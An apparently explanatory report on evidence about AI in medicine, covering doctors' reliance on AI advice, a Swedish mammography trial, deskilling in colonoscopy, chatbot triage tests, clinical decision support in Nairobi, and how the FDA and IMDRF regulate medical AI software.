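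Cabitza and colleagues also report that appropriate reliance was only 28% overall and below 50% in every setting. These figures sound worse than they are because the measure is very strict. If the participant and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the participant becomes more confident after seeing the AI's answer. In the example of the 100 neck scans, a doctor who correctly resolved all 30 disagreements with the AI but never changed in confidence would score 30%. The counts of accepted and rejected corrections are better evidence of how well the participants used the AI.

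The order of events may explain much of the contrast with the trial in Pakistan. Participants who had already committed to a diagnosis had something to defend, while the physicians in Pakistan could read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming an opinion. The kind of advice also differed, and a bare diagnosis from a simulated AI is easier to dismiss than several fluent paragraphs of reasoning. If the order is the main reason, a hospital could protect its doctors from bad advice by having them make a diagnosis before they see it, but they would then probably ignore more of the good advice.

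Whether that is a good exchange depends on the task. A doctor who rejects a correct suggestion makes the same mistake she would have made without AI, so the patient is no worse off. But if she gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, she harms a patient she would otherwise have treated properly. Ignoring good advice was the more common error in these six settings, but it is more harmful overall only if the lost benefits add up to more than the new injuries.

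### Mammography, where a trial measured the whole arrangement

The evidence for using AI in breast cancer screening is much better than the evidence for any general use of AI in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. An earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

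| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women wrongly suspected of having cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists working with AI found a larger share of the cancers, and the difference was statistically significant. The trial's main purpose, however, was to compare rates of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and are often more aggressive. These were 12% less common with AI, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that screening with AI would be acceptable if it could not plausibly lead to over 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly met that standard.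 The trial shows that the AI can save almost half of the reading work without making screening much less safe. It does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's article says that AI does.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those that come to light between screenings). The two numbers should have been much closer if the AI had mainly caught tumours that would otherwise have become interval cancers, though chance may account for part of the gap. Many of the other extra tumours would presumably have come to light later, and finding them early may have helped. Some might never have caused trouble, and those women were treated unnecessarily. The improvement was in finding invasive cancers and not cancers *in situ*, which is somewhat reassuring because cancers *in situ* have not spread into surrounding tissue and are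 more likely to stay harmless.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so its results may not carry over to a clinic with junior staff or a different product. But for this product and this way of working, there is no need to estimate separately how well radiologists correct the AI's errors, because the results already include every error they failed to correct. No comparable trial exists for doctors who ask a chatbot about whatever comes up during the day, and one would be hard to design because the questions and the ways of using the answers vary so much.

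### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Doctors can correct an AI system only if they still have the skill to do so. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). After introducing AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it.

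The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to depend on the AI's markings and looked less carefully when there were none.

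A serious weakness of the study is that the doctors' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over similar periods. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier and more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen by chance alone when an unusually good period ends.

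Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If the only change had been that doctors became worse at working without AI, their detection rate with AI should have been at least as high as before. Something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may have lowered both rates. The doctors may also have become less attentive with or without AI, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss.

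In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish between automation bias and a gradual shift of attention away from tasks that a reliable tool does well. They think this shift can be harmless if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a prospective trial has since found that doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

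AI seems to help while doctors are using it. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals, in which doctors at every skill level found more adenomas with AI. The benefit to patients is less certain, because many of the additional adenomas are tiny, doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI prevents cancers or deaths. If doctors lose skill from relying on AI, some trials have also overstated its benefit, because the doctors working without AI for comparison would have performed below their usual standard.

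The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is weak so far. Hospitals still have good reason to check for a loss of skill, because it would become apparent only when the AI failed.

### Whether a doctor's review makes an inaccurate tool safe

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. Yet developers and hospitals often defend an imperfect tool by saying that a doctor will review its output. How well this review protects patients depends on the share of the tool's errors that the doctor catches. Suppose an AI system misreads 5% of mammograms, and a hospital expects its radiologists to catch four out of five of these errors. It would then expect wrong readings to affect 1% of patients. But if the radiologists did only as well as those in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the share would be 2.7% with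 the most experienced and 4% with the least experienced, about three to four times what the hospital expected.

Doctors are also probably least likely to catch the AI's errors where they most want help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

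Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to notice, because everything in an incomplete plan may be correct. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so a reviewer who only looks for mistakes in the answer will miss much of the danger. She would do better to write down her own plan before reading the answer, or to compare the answer with a guideline's checklist.

Explaining the AI's reasoning to the reviewer seems to add little protection against the AI's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour's team in which systematically biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A second AI system may be a more useful reviewer if it makes different mistakes from the first. Wu and colleagues found that plans improved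 more when a model from another company reviewed them than when a model reviewed its own work. However, the results depended heavily on a strong model doing the final review, and a weak one could make a good plan worse.

Doctors' review of AI advice may work better in ordinary practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors had help from a chatbot. If those doctors had simply copied the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that doctors would catch a rare dangerous error, because a few harmful changes would not show up in a comparison of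 average notes.

Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, suggests in comments published by the Science Media Centre that a doctor may find it less risky to agree with an AI system than to overrule it and have to defend the decision if it turns out badly. A hospital that counts on its doctors to overrule the AI should therefore not treat every mistaken override as a failing, or the doctors will soon stop overruling it.

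A doctor's review makes many tools safer, but a hospital has to measure the effect to know how large it is. One way is to plant errors, including omissions, in simulated cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many the doctors catch. The sample has to be reasonably large, because if doctors catch 45 of 50 errors, their true catch rate could still be as low as 78%. The rate may also be lower in ordinary work, when doctors don't know they are being tested.

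## Patients and clinics with no better source at hand

The case against acting on a general source depends on whether the reader can reasonably get a better one. Suppose two people are sailing a week from land when one falls ill and will almost certainly die without an operation. The radio is broken, the other sailor has never operated on anyone, and the only medical information on board is an encyclopedia on a laptop.

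Suppose the patient has a 5% chance of surviving without surgery. An amateur following correct instructions would raise that chance to 30%, and one following wrong instructions would lower it to zero. Correct instructions therefore gain 25 percentage points and wrong ones lose 5, so the required accuracy is 5/(5 + 25), or about 17%. The sailor should operate if the encyclopedia's chance of being right is higher than that, even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. No hospital would accept such a source, because its patients have much more to lose from a wrong answer.

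Operating could still be a mistake, most obviously if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the instructions have a 50% chance of being right, so operating gives the patient a 15% chance of survival. If the patient might instead have an illness that 60% of people survive without surgery, operating is the better choice only if the sailor is more than about 82% sure of the fatal diagnosis. A confident but wrong diagnosis can therefore lead to an operation that kills someone who would have recovered, even if the surgical instructions are perfect.

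Waiting may also be better than it looks. Suppose a ship with a surgeon will pass tomorrow, the patient has a 45% chance of surviving until then, and the surgeon would save 90% of such patients. Waiting then gives him about a 40% chance of survival, which is more than the amateur could offer even with flawless instructions. This calculation also covers only survival. A patient who would rather die quietly than have a friend cut him open without an anaesthetic has more to lose from a failed operation, and if he is conscious, he should decide whether to have it.

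Few patients have no alternative to a chatbot. A woman whose chest feels tight on a Saturday night can use her own judgement or a search engine, wait until Monday, or go to an emergency department and perhaps pay heavily for it. Wu and colleagues found that every AI system they tested did better than doing nothing for the patient, but she would do something even without a chatbot, so she needs to know whether using one would lead her to a better decision than she would otherwise make.

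### Chatbots compared with people's usual sources

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 people in the UK, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Participants had to identify what was wrong and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers assigned some to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and let the others use any other method. Most of the others used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

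The models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant advantage over the chatbot users. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

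Reports of the trial concentrated on the fall from 95% to 35%, but the choice of action matters more to a patient. The models chose the wrong action over 40% of the time even when given the full scenario. Accuracy fell only about another 12 points when users talked to the models, so better communication alone would not have made these models good advisers on where to go.

Some of the failures came from what people typed. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that users often didn't know which facts the model needed, and struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones in the same reply. Two participants with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a sudden "worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other described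 a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o said it might be a migraine and suggested rest in a dark room. Participants also sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis.

People reading a script may describe symptoms less well than people who have them. All three models also date from 2024, so current chatbots may do better, especially if they ask for missing facts. But the trial's comparison is the right one for someone without a doctor, and the results suggest that in late 2024 such a person gained nothing by choosing a chatbot over a search engine.

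The widely reported finding that half of chatbots' medical answers are problematic is less informative about ordinary use. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for a study in *BMJ Open*. Two experts rated the answers, and 49.6% were judged problematic (HealthDay, 2026). BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that 20% were highly problematic. The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem.

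Two other findings matter more to a patient with nobody else to ask. The chatbots declined to answer only two of the 250 questions, and none gave a fully accurate list of references. Looking up the references is the easiest way for such a patient to check an answer, but they were often incomplete or invented.

### Whether chatbots miss emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for the public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each version had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, mentioned obstacles to getting care, or had family or friends play down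 the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies. Those answers covered only two conditions. It underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis, anaphylaxis and a torn aorta, it made no such errors in 128 answers. The 52% figure therefore mostly reflects one asthma patient, whose attack ChatGPT Health often described as a moderate flare-up.

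An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test misrepresents how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. According to Digital Health Insights, the company says that people are meant to add details in reply to follow-up questions, whereas the test prompts required an immediate choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get worse advice, because their descriptions are less complete than a clinician's.

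In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format matters. They gave the cases used to test ChatGPT Health to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original format, the models underestimated the urgency of the four emergency descriptions in 17% of answers. This rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. When the models had to answer the same reworded messages with a single letter, the share was 21%.

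All the free answers that counted as misses were classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But many advised the patient to get help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. A clinician who reviewed some of these answers thought the advice was safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. So 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. OpenAI's objection is only partly right, though, since free answers scored worse on these cases than forced choices did. Some patients also can't follow conditional advice, for example because they have no glucose meter to check their blood sugar.

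Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a worrying problem unrelated to the four options. In one case, a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 variants when the prompt described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Nobody could learn when to rely on a safeguard that disappears when normal test results are added.

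A later test provides better evidence on emergencies in general. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three models (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). The models answered in their own words, and the urgency scale had a separate level for same-day care. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With only 50 questions, even the best model's true rate could be as high as 19%. When asked the same question again, the models gave inconsistent advice between 6% (ChatGPT-5.5) and 15% (Grok 4.1) of the time. No human users took part, so the test does not show whether newer models have overcome the difficulties in Bean and colleagues' trial.

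None of the three triage tests measured what patients would have done without the chatbot. Advice to see a doctor within two days may help an asthma patient who would otherwise have stayed at home, but it could kill one who would otherwise have gone to the hospital immediately.

### A chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor

Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves what to mention. Google's AMIE, a chatbot for taking medical histories, asks the questions instead. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, uses it to choose the next question, and summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. It suggests what might be wrong only after these steps.

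In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston in 2025. A hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment while a doctor watched on a video call, ready to intervene. No doctor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but on three occasions the doctor added something, for example to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. With only a hundred conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3%.

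Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of possibilities had included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended, and it was AMIE's first suggestion for 56%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. The patients' doctors received its list before the appointment, and no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 patients, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to judge it. Evaluators who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's care plans and the doctors'. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value, which matters most to patients with little money.

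The study shows the arrangement is workable, but it had no comparison group and provides little evidence about people who cannot see a doctor. Every participant already had an appointment, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems, and anyone whose main language was not English or who had only a phone to chat on. Many of the people with the fewest alternatives would not have qualified.

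### A second check for clinicians in Nairobi

Some clinics also lack a better source. At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, clinical officers see most of the patients. They have three years of academic training and a supervised year of practice, and they treat everything from infants' fevers to chronic disease. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Penda gave half of these officers an AI tool for catching mistakes.

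The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, it checks the entry against local guidelines and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must read and acknowledge a red one before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

Penda randomly chose which clinicians at each of 15 clinics would have the tool, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. The table shows approximate error rates, calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits per error prevented.

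| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

Even with AI, nearly half of the visits had a treatment error, a rate that would be alarming in a well-staffed hospital. If the ratings are right, Penda's patients were still better off, because the alternative was the same clinicians without the tool. The absolute improvement was also large, at about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits.

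The ratings may overstate the benefit. The physicians judged written records, so clinicians could score better if AI Consult prompted them to write fuller notes, even if they treated patients no differently. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped to analyse it. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm, though such reports tend to miss harm that nobody recognised.

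In the first month, clinicians who could see the tool's red alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who could not. Penda then coached the clinicians, appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. After that, they acted on the alerts much more often. The share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red also fell from 45% to 35% by the end, which suggests that clinicians had learned from the corrections. A clinic that bought the same software without this coaching and support might get much less from it.

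### What to tell the public

Some doctors think people should be warned against using chatbots for serious medical questions. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of Bean and colleagues' trial, says asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous because the model may miss that someone needs urgent help. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, named medical chatbots the most significant health technology hazard of 2026, according to Science News. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, calls for publicity campaigns about the dangers. It acknowledges that chatbots have no waiting lists, are often free, and attract people where mental health care is scarce, but says the present risks are too great not to warn the public.

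Others reply that such warnings leave out why people ask. A commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* argues that patients increasingly rely on chatbots because they have poor access to health care, not because they like the technology, according to GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026). Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" and that developers should find out where they fail and add safeguards. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour from a hospital.

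Poor access to care only partly explains why people use chatbots, at least in the United States, where Pew's survey found more use among upper-income adults than lower-income ones. It is also unclear how many doctor visits chatbots replace, because KFF's March poll does not show whether the people who never followed up with a doctor would have seen one without AI.

Whether a warning helps depends on what people do instead of asking an AI. If they see a doctor, they will usually get better advice. If they use a search engine, Bean and colleagues' results suggest that little will change. If they stop looking for help, some will be worse off.

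The right advice also depends on how hard it is to reach care. Suppose two people have the same symptoms, with a 10% chance of an emergency. One lives beside a hospital and should go if the chance is above 1%. The other would lose two days' wages and face a long journey, and should go only if it is above 5%. Without a chatbot, both should go. Now suppose a chatbot that never raises false alarms tells them it is not an emergency. If it misses 8% of emergencies, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in Xiao and colleagues' test, the chance falls to 0.9%, and both can stay at home. If it misses 22%, as Grok 4.1 did, the chance is 2.4%, so the first person should still go but the second need not. If it misses 52%, the chance is 5.5%, and both should still go.

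These miss rates come from well-written questions, and people who leave out important symptoms will get worse advice. A campaign could therefore reasonably tell people to act on a chatbot's advice to seek urgent care, but not to cancel a visit because its advice was reassuring. ChatGPT Health did not recommend the emergency department for any of the clearly minor cases, so following its most urgent advice would have caused few wasted trips. However, it recommended a doctor's appointment for 65% of those cases, and people who struggle to pay for one have reason to be more selective about following that advice.

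When care is hard to reach, a patient may be right to use a chatbot even if the health service is wrong to offer nothing else. A patient in a village without a clinic has to choose among the sources that exist, but a health ministry may be able to open a clinic or pay for a telephone line staffed by nurses. If it provides a chatbot instead, it has to compare the chatbot with what the same money could have bought.

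## How medical regulators grade requirements by consequence

Medical regulators decide which products companies may sell as medical tools and what evidence the companies must provide. They generally ask for more evidence when a wrong output could do more harm. They sort products into a few broad classes and impose stricter duties on the higher ones, but they do not work out a required accuracy for each task.

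### The international categories for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) categorizes software by how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output leads to action. The categories apply to software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a machine.

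| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death or long-term disability. If a condition is serious, mistakes can still cause lasting harm or an unnecessary biopsy, but there is normally time to notice them. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment.

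IMDRF's examples include software that uses brain scans to tell whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed. Doctors use the result to choose treatment immediately, and the wrong treatment can kill, so the software is in Category IV. A calculator that helps diabetic patients work out their insulin dose is in Category II. Software that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to look at later is in Category I.

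The insulin calculator's category is debatable. IMDRF treats it as an aid for a serious condition that is not normally time-critical. But the same document counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. Someone adjusting a dose before dinner usually has no such support, so that rule would move the calculator to Category III.

In decision theory terms, the table's rows roughly represent the loss from an error, and its columns represent the chance that somebody catches the error in time. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is cancerous is in Category IV, while software that tracks the lesion's growth to supplement a doctor's other information is in Category III. Combining the two factors can put software with very different potential for harm in the same category. Category III includes both sound therapy for tinnitus and software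 that plans radiation treatment for tumours, although an error in the radiation plan could do far more harm.

IMDRF gives no maximum error rate for any category, and a product's category does not depend on how accurate the product is. The scheme is also not a legal classification. National regulators have their own rules, which sometimes treat the same product quite differently.

### When US law exempts decision support

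The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
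2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations, and does not replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

These criteria only partly follow the consequences of an error. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist can be exempt if it shows the studies behind the ranking and the drugs' warnings. Software that listens to a cough to diagnose a sinus infection is a device, because it analyses a signal. A wrong choice of chemotherapy would usually do much more harm than a missed sinus infection, but the oncologist can read the studies and disagree. The criteria therefore depend heavily on whether a professional can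 catch the error.

Time-critical software also falls outside the exemption, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. One example is a program that searches a patient's record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm. Similarly, the FDA intends to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke over the next 24 hours, but not one that uses the same information to predict the patient's future risk.

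The exemption also covers only advice to professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. The insulin calculator doesn't qualify for the exemption because patients use it and because the FDA, unlike IMDRF, considers the decision time-critical. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk devices, so not every device is reviewed before sale.

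### Single recommendations and automation bias

The FDA changed its approach to software that recommends one option instead of a list. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that new guidance replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the change as a relaxation. Software that gives a specific directive still fails the third criterion for exemption from device regulation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

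For example, a program may now recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. This is sensible when there is only one good option, because adding worse ones to make a list would help nobody. But it can be hard to decide when that is the case, and the National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge it. The answer can also vary between patients. An antibiotic may be the only reasonable choice for most people with an infection but dangerous for someone with an allergy, and software that overlooks the allergy will still recommend it.

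Professionals may also find it hard to resist a single firm answer. The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software did not prompt them. It says the bias increases in urgent situations, when they have too little time to consider other information.

For software that is not time-critical, the FDA mainly recommends that developers explain to the professional, in plain language, what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but does not say enough about those cases or about which factors influenced each recommendation. The FDA therefore classifies the program as a device, even though doctors have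 plenty of time to consider its advice.

Such information helps a doctor who has a reason to look at it. But the criterion concerns whether the developer intends doctors to be able to review the advice, not how often they catch its mistakes. The FDA says some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that doctors must catch. In trials with planted errors, doctors who were free to question AI advice often followed it anyway, so letting doctors review the advice is weak evidence that a product is safe.

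### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

LLMs are hard to fit into these rules because the same product can list options in one reply and tell the user what to do in the next. In a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, the FDA suggested assessing the risk of devices that use generative AI by how independently the software acts and how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output.

Software at the low end of the first scale gives information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, without directing anyone to act. At the second level, the information directs action. At the third, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts fully autonomously. The table gives some of the FDA's examples, as reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

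| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Under this approach, an instruction still counts as an instruction even if it adds "talk to your doctor". The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that starts with general information can end with advice to change a dose. Software for patients may count as riskier because patients are less able to spot errors. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few.

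The FDA proposes to evaluate generative AI somewhat as the medical profession evaluates doctors, who take examinations and then work under supervision. Developers would first run large numbers of test questions on the finished product rather than the underlying model, which may behave differently once a company has added its own instructions and search tools. The tests would cover ten areas, including recognising emergencies, calculating doses, performance for different groups of patients, and admitting uncertainty. Both false confidence and refusing too many reasonable questions would count as safety failures.

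Some products would then need evidence from more realistic settings. The options range from running the software on old patient records to a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial. Shadow deployment is an intermediate option, in which the software processes current cases but treating staff do not see its output. This can reveal errors without exposing patients to them, but it cannot show how doctors would respond to the advice.

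Several of the paper's 26 questions concern how good the evidence should be. The FDA asks how many cases a study needs, and suggests comparing open-ended answers with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician in practice". A product slightly better than the median clinician might fall well short of the panel's consensus, but it could still help patients who would otherwise see the median clinician. The panel is the more relevant standard for patients who already have access to specialists.

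The FDA also asks whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. That is a good reason to monitor every product, but not to reduce testing for products whose errors could kill. If an AI system recommends a poor rash cream, the company can learn from the mistake with little harm to patients, but if the system misjudges a stroke treatment, the company may discover the problem only after a patient has died.

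### Comments on the proposals, and what happens next

The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants clear criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It warns that if a small difference in classification brings a large difference in regulation, companies will design products to qualify for the lighter regulation. It also wants the FDA to use the scales to guide risk management and evidence gathering, not to determine a product's legal class.

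The Chamber opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It points out that information to discuss at a future appointment is much less risky than advice to change a medication immediately. The distinction is fair, but it depends on a professional seeing the information before anyone acts on it. A patient who asks about chest pain on a Saturday night has no such protection, so a stricter starting point for patient software seems reasonable, as long as developers are allowed to show that their product includes a real safeguard.

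*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of their products, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of the model itself, since a clinic can hardly investigate how a company trained it. But even if the FDA makes developers responsible, hospitals should still measure how often their own staff catch the model's errors and whether their patients resemble those in the developer's tests, because only hospitals can do so.

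Some patient advocates think the proposals cover too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health.

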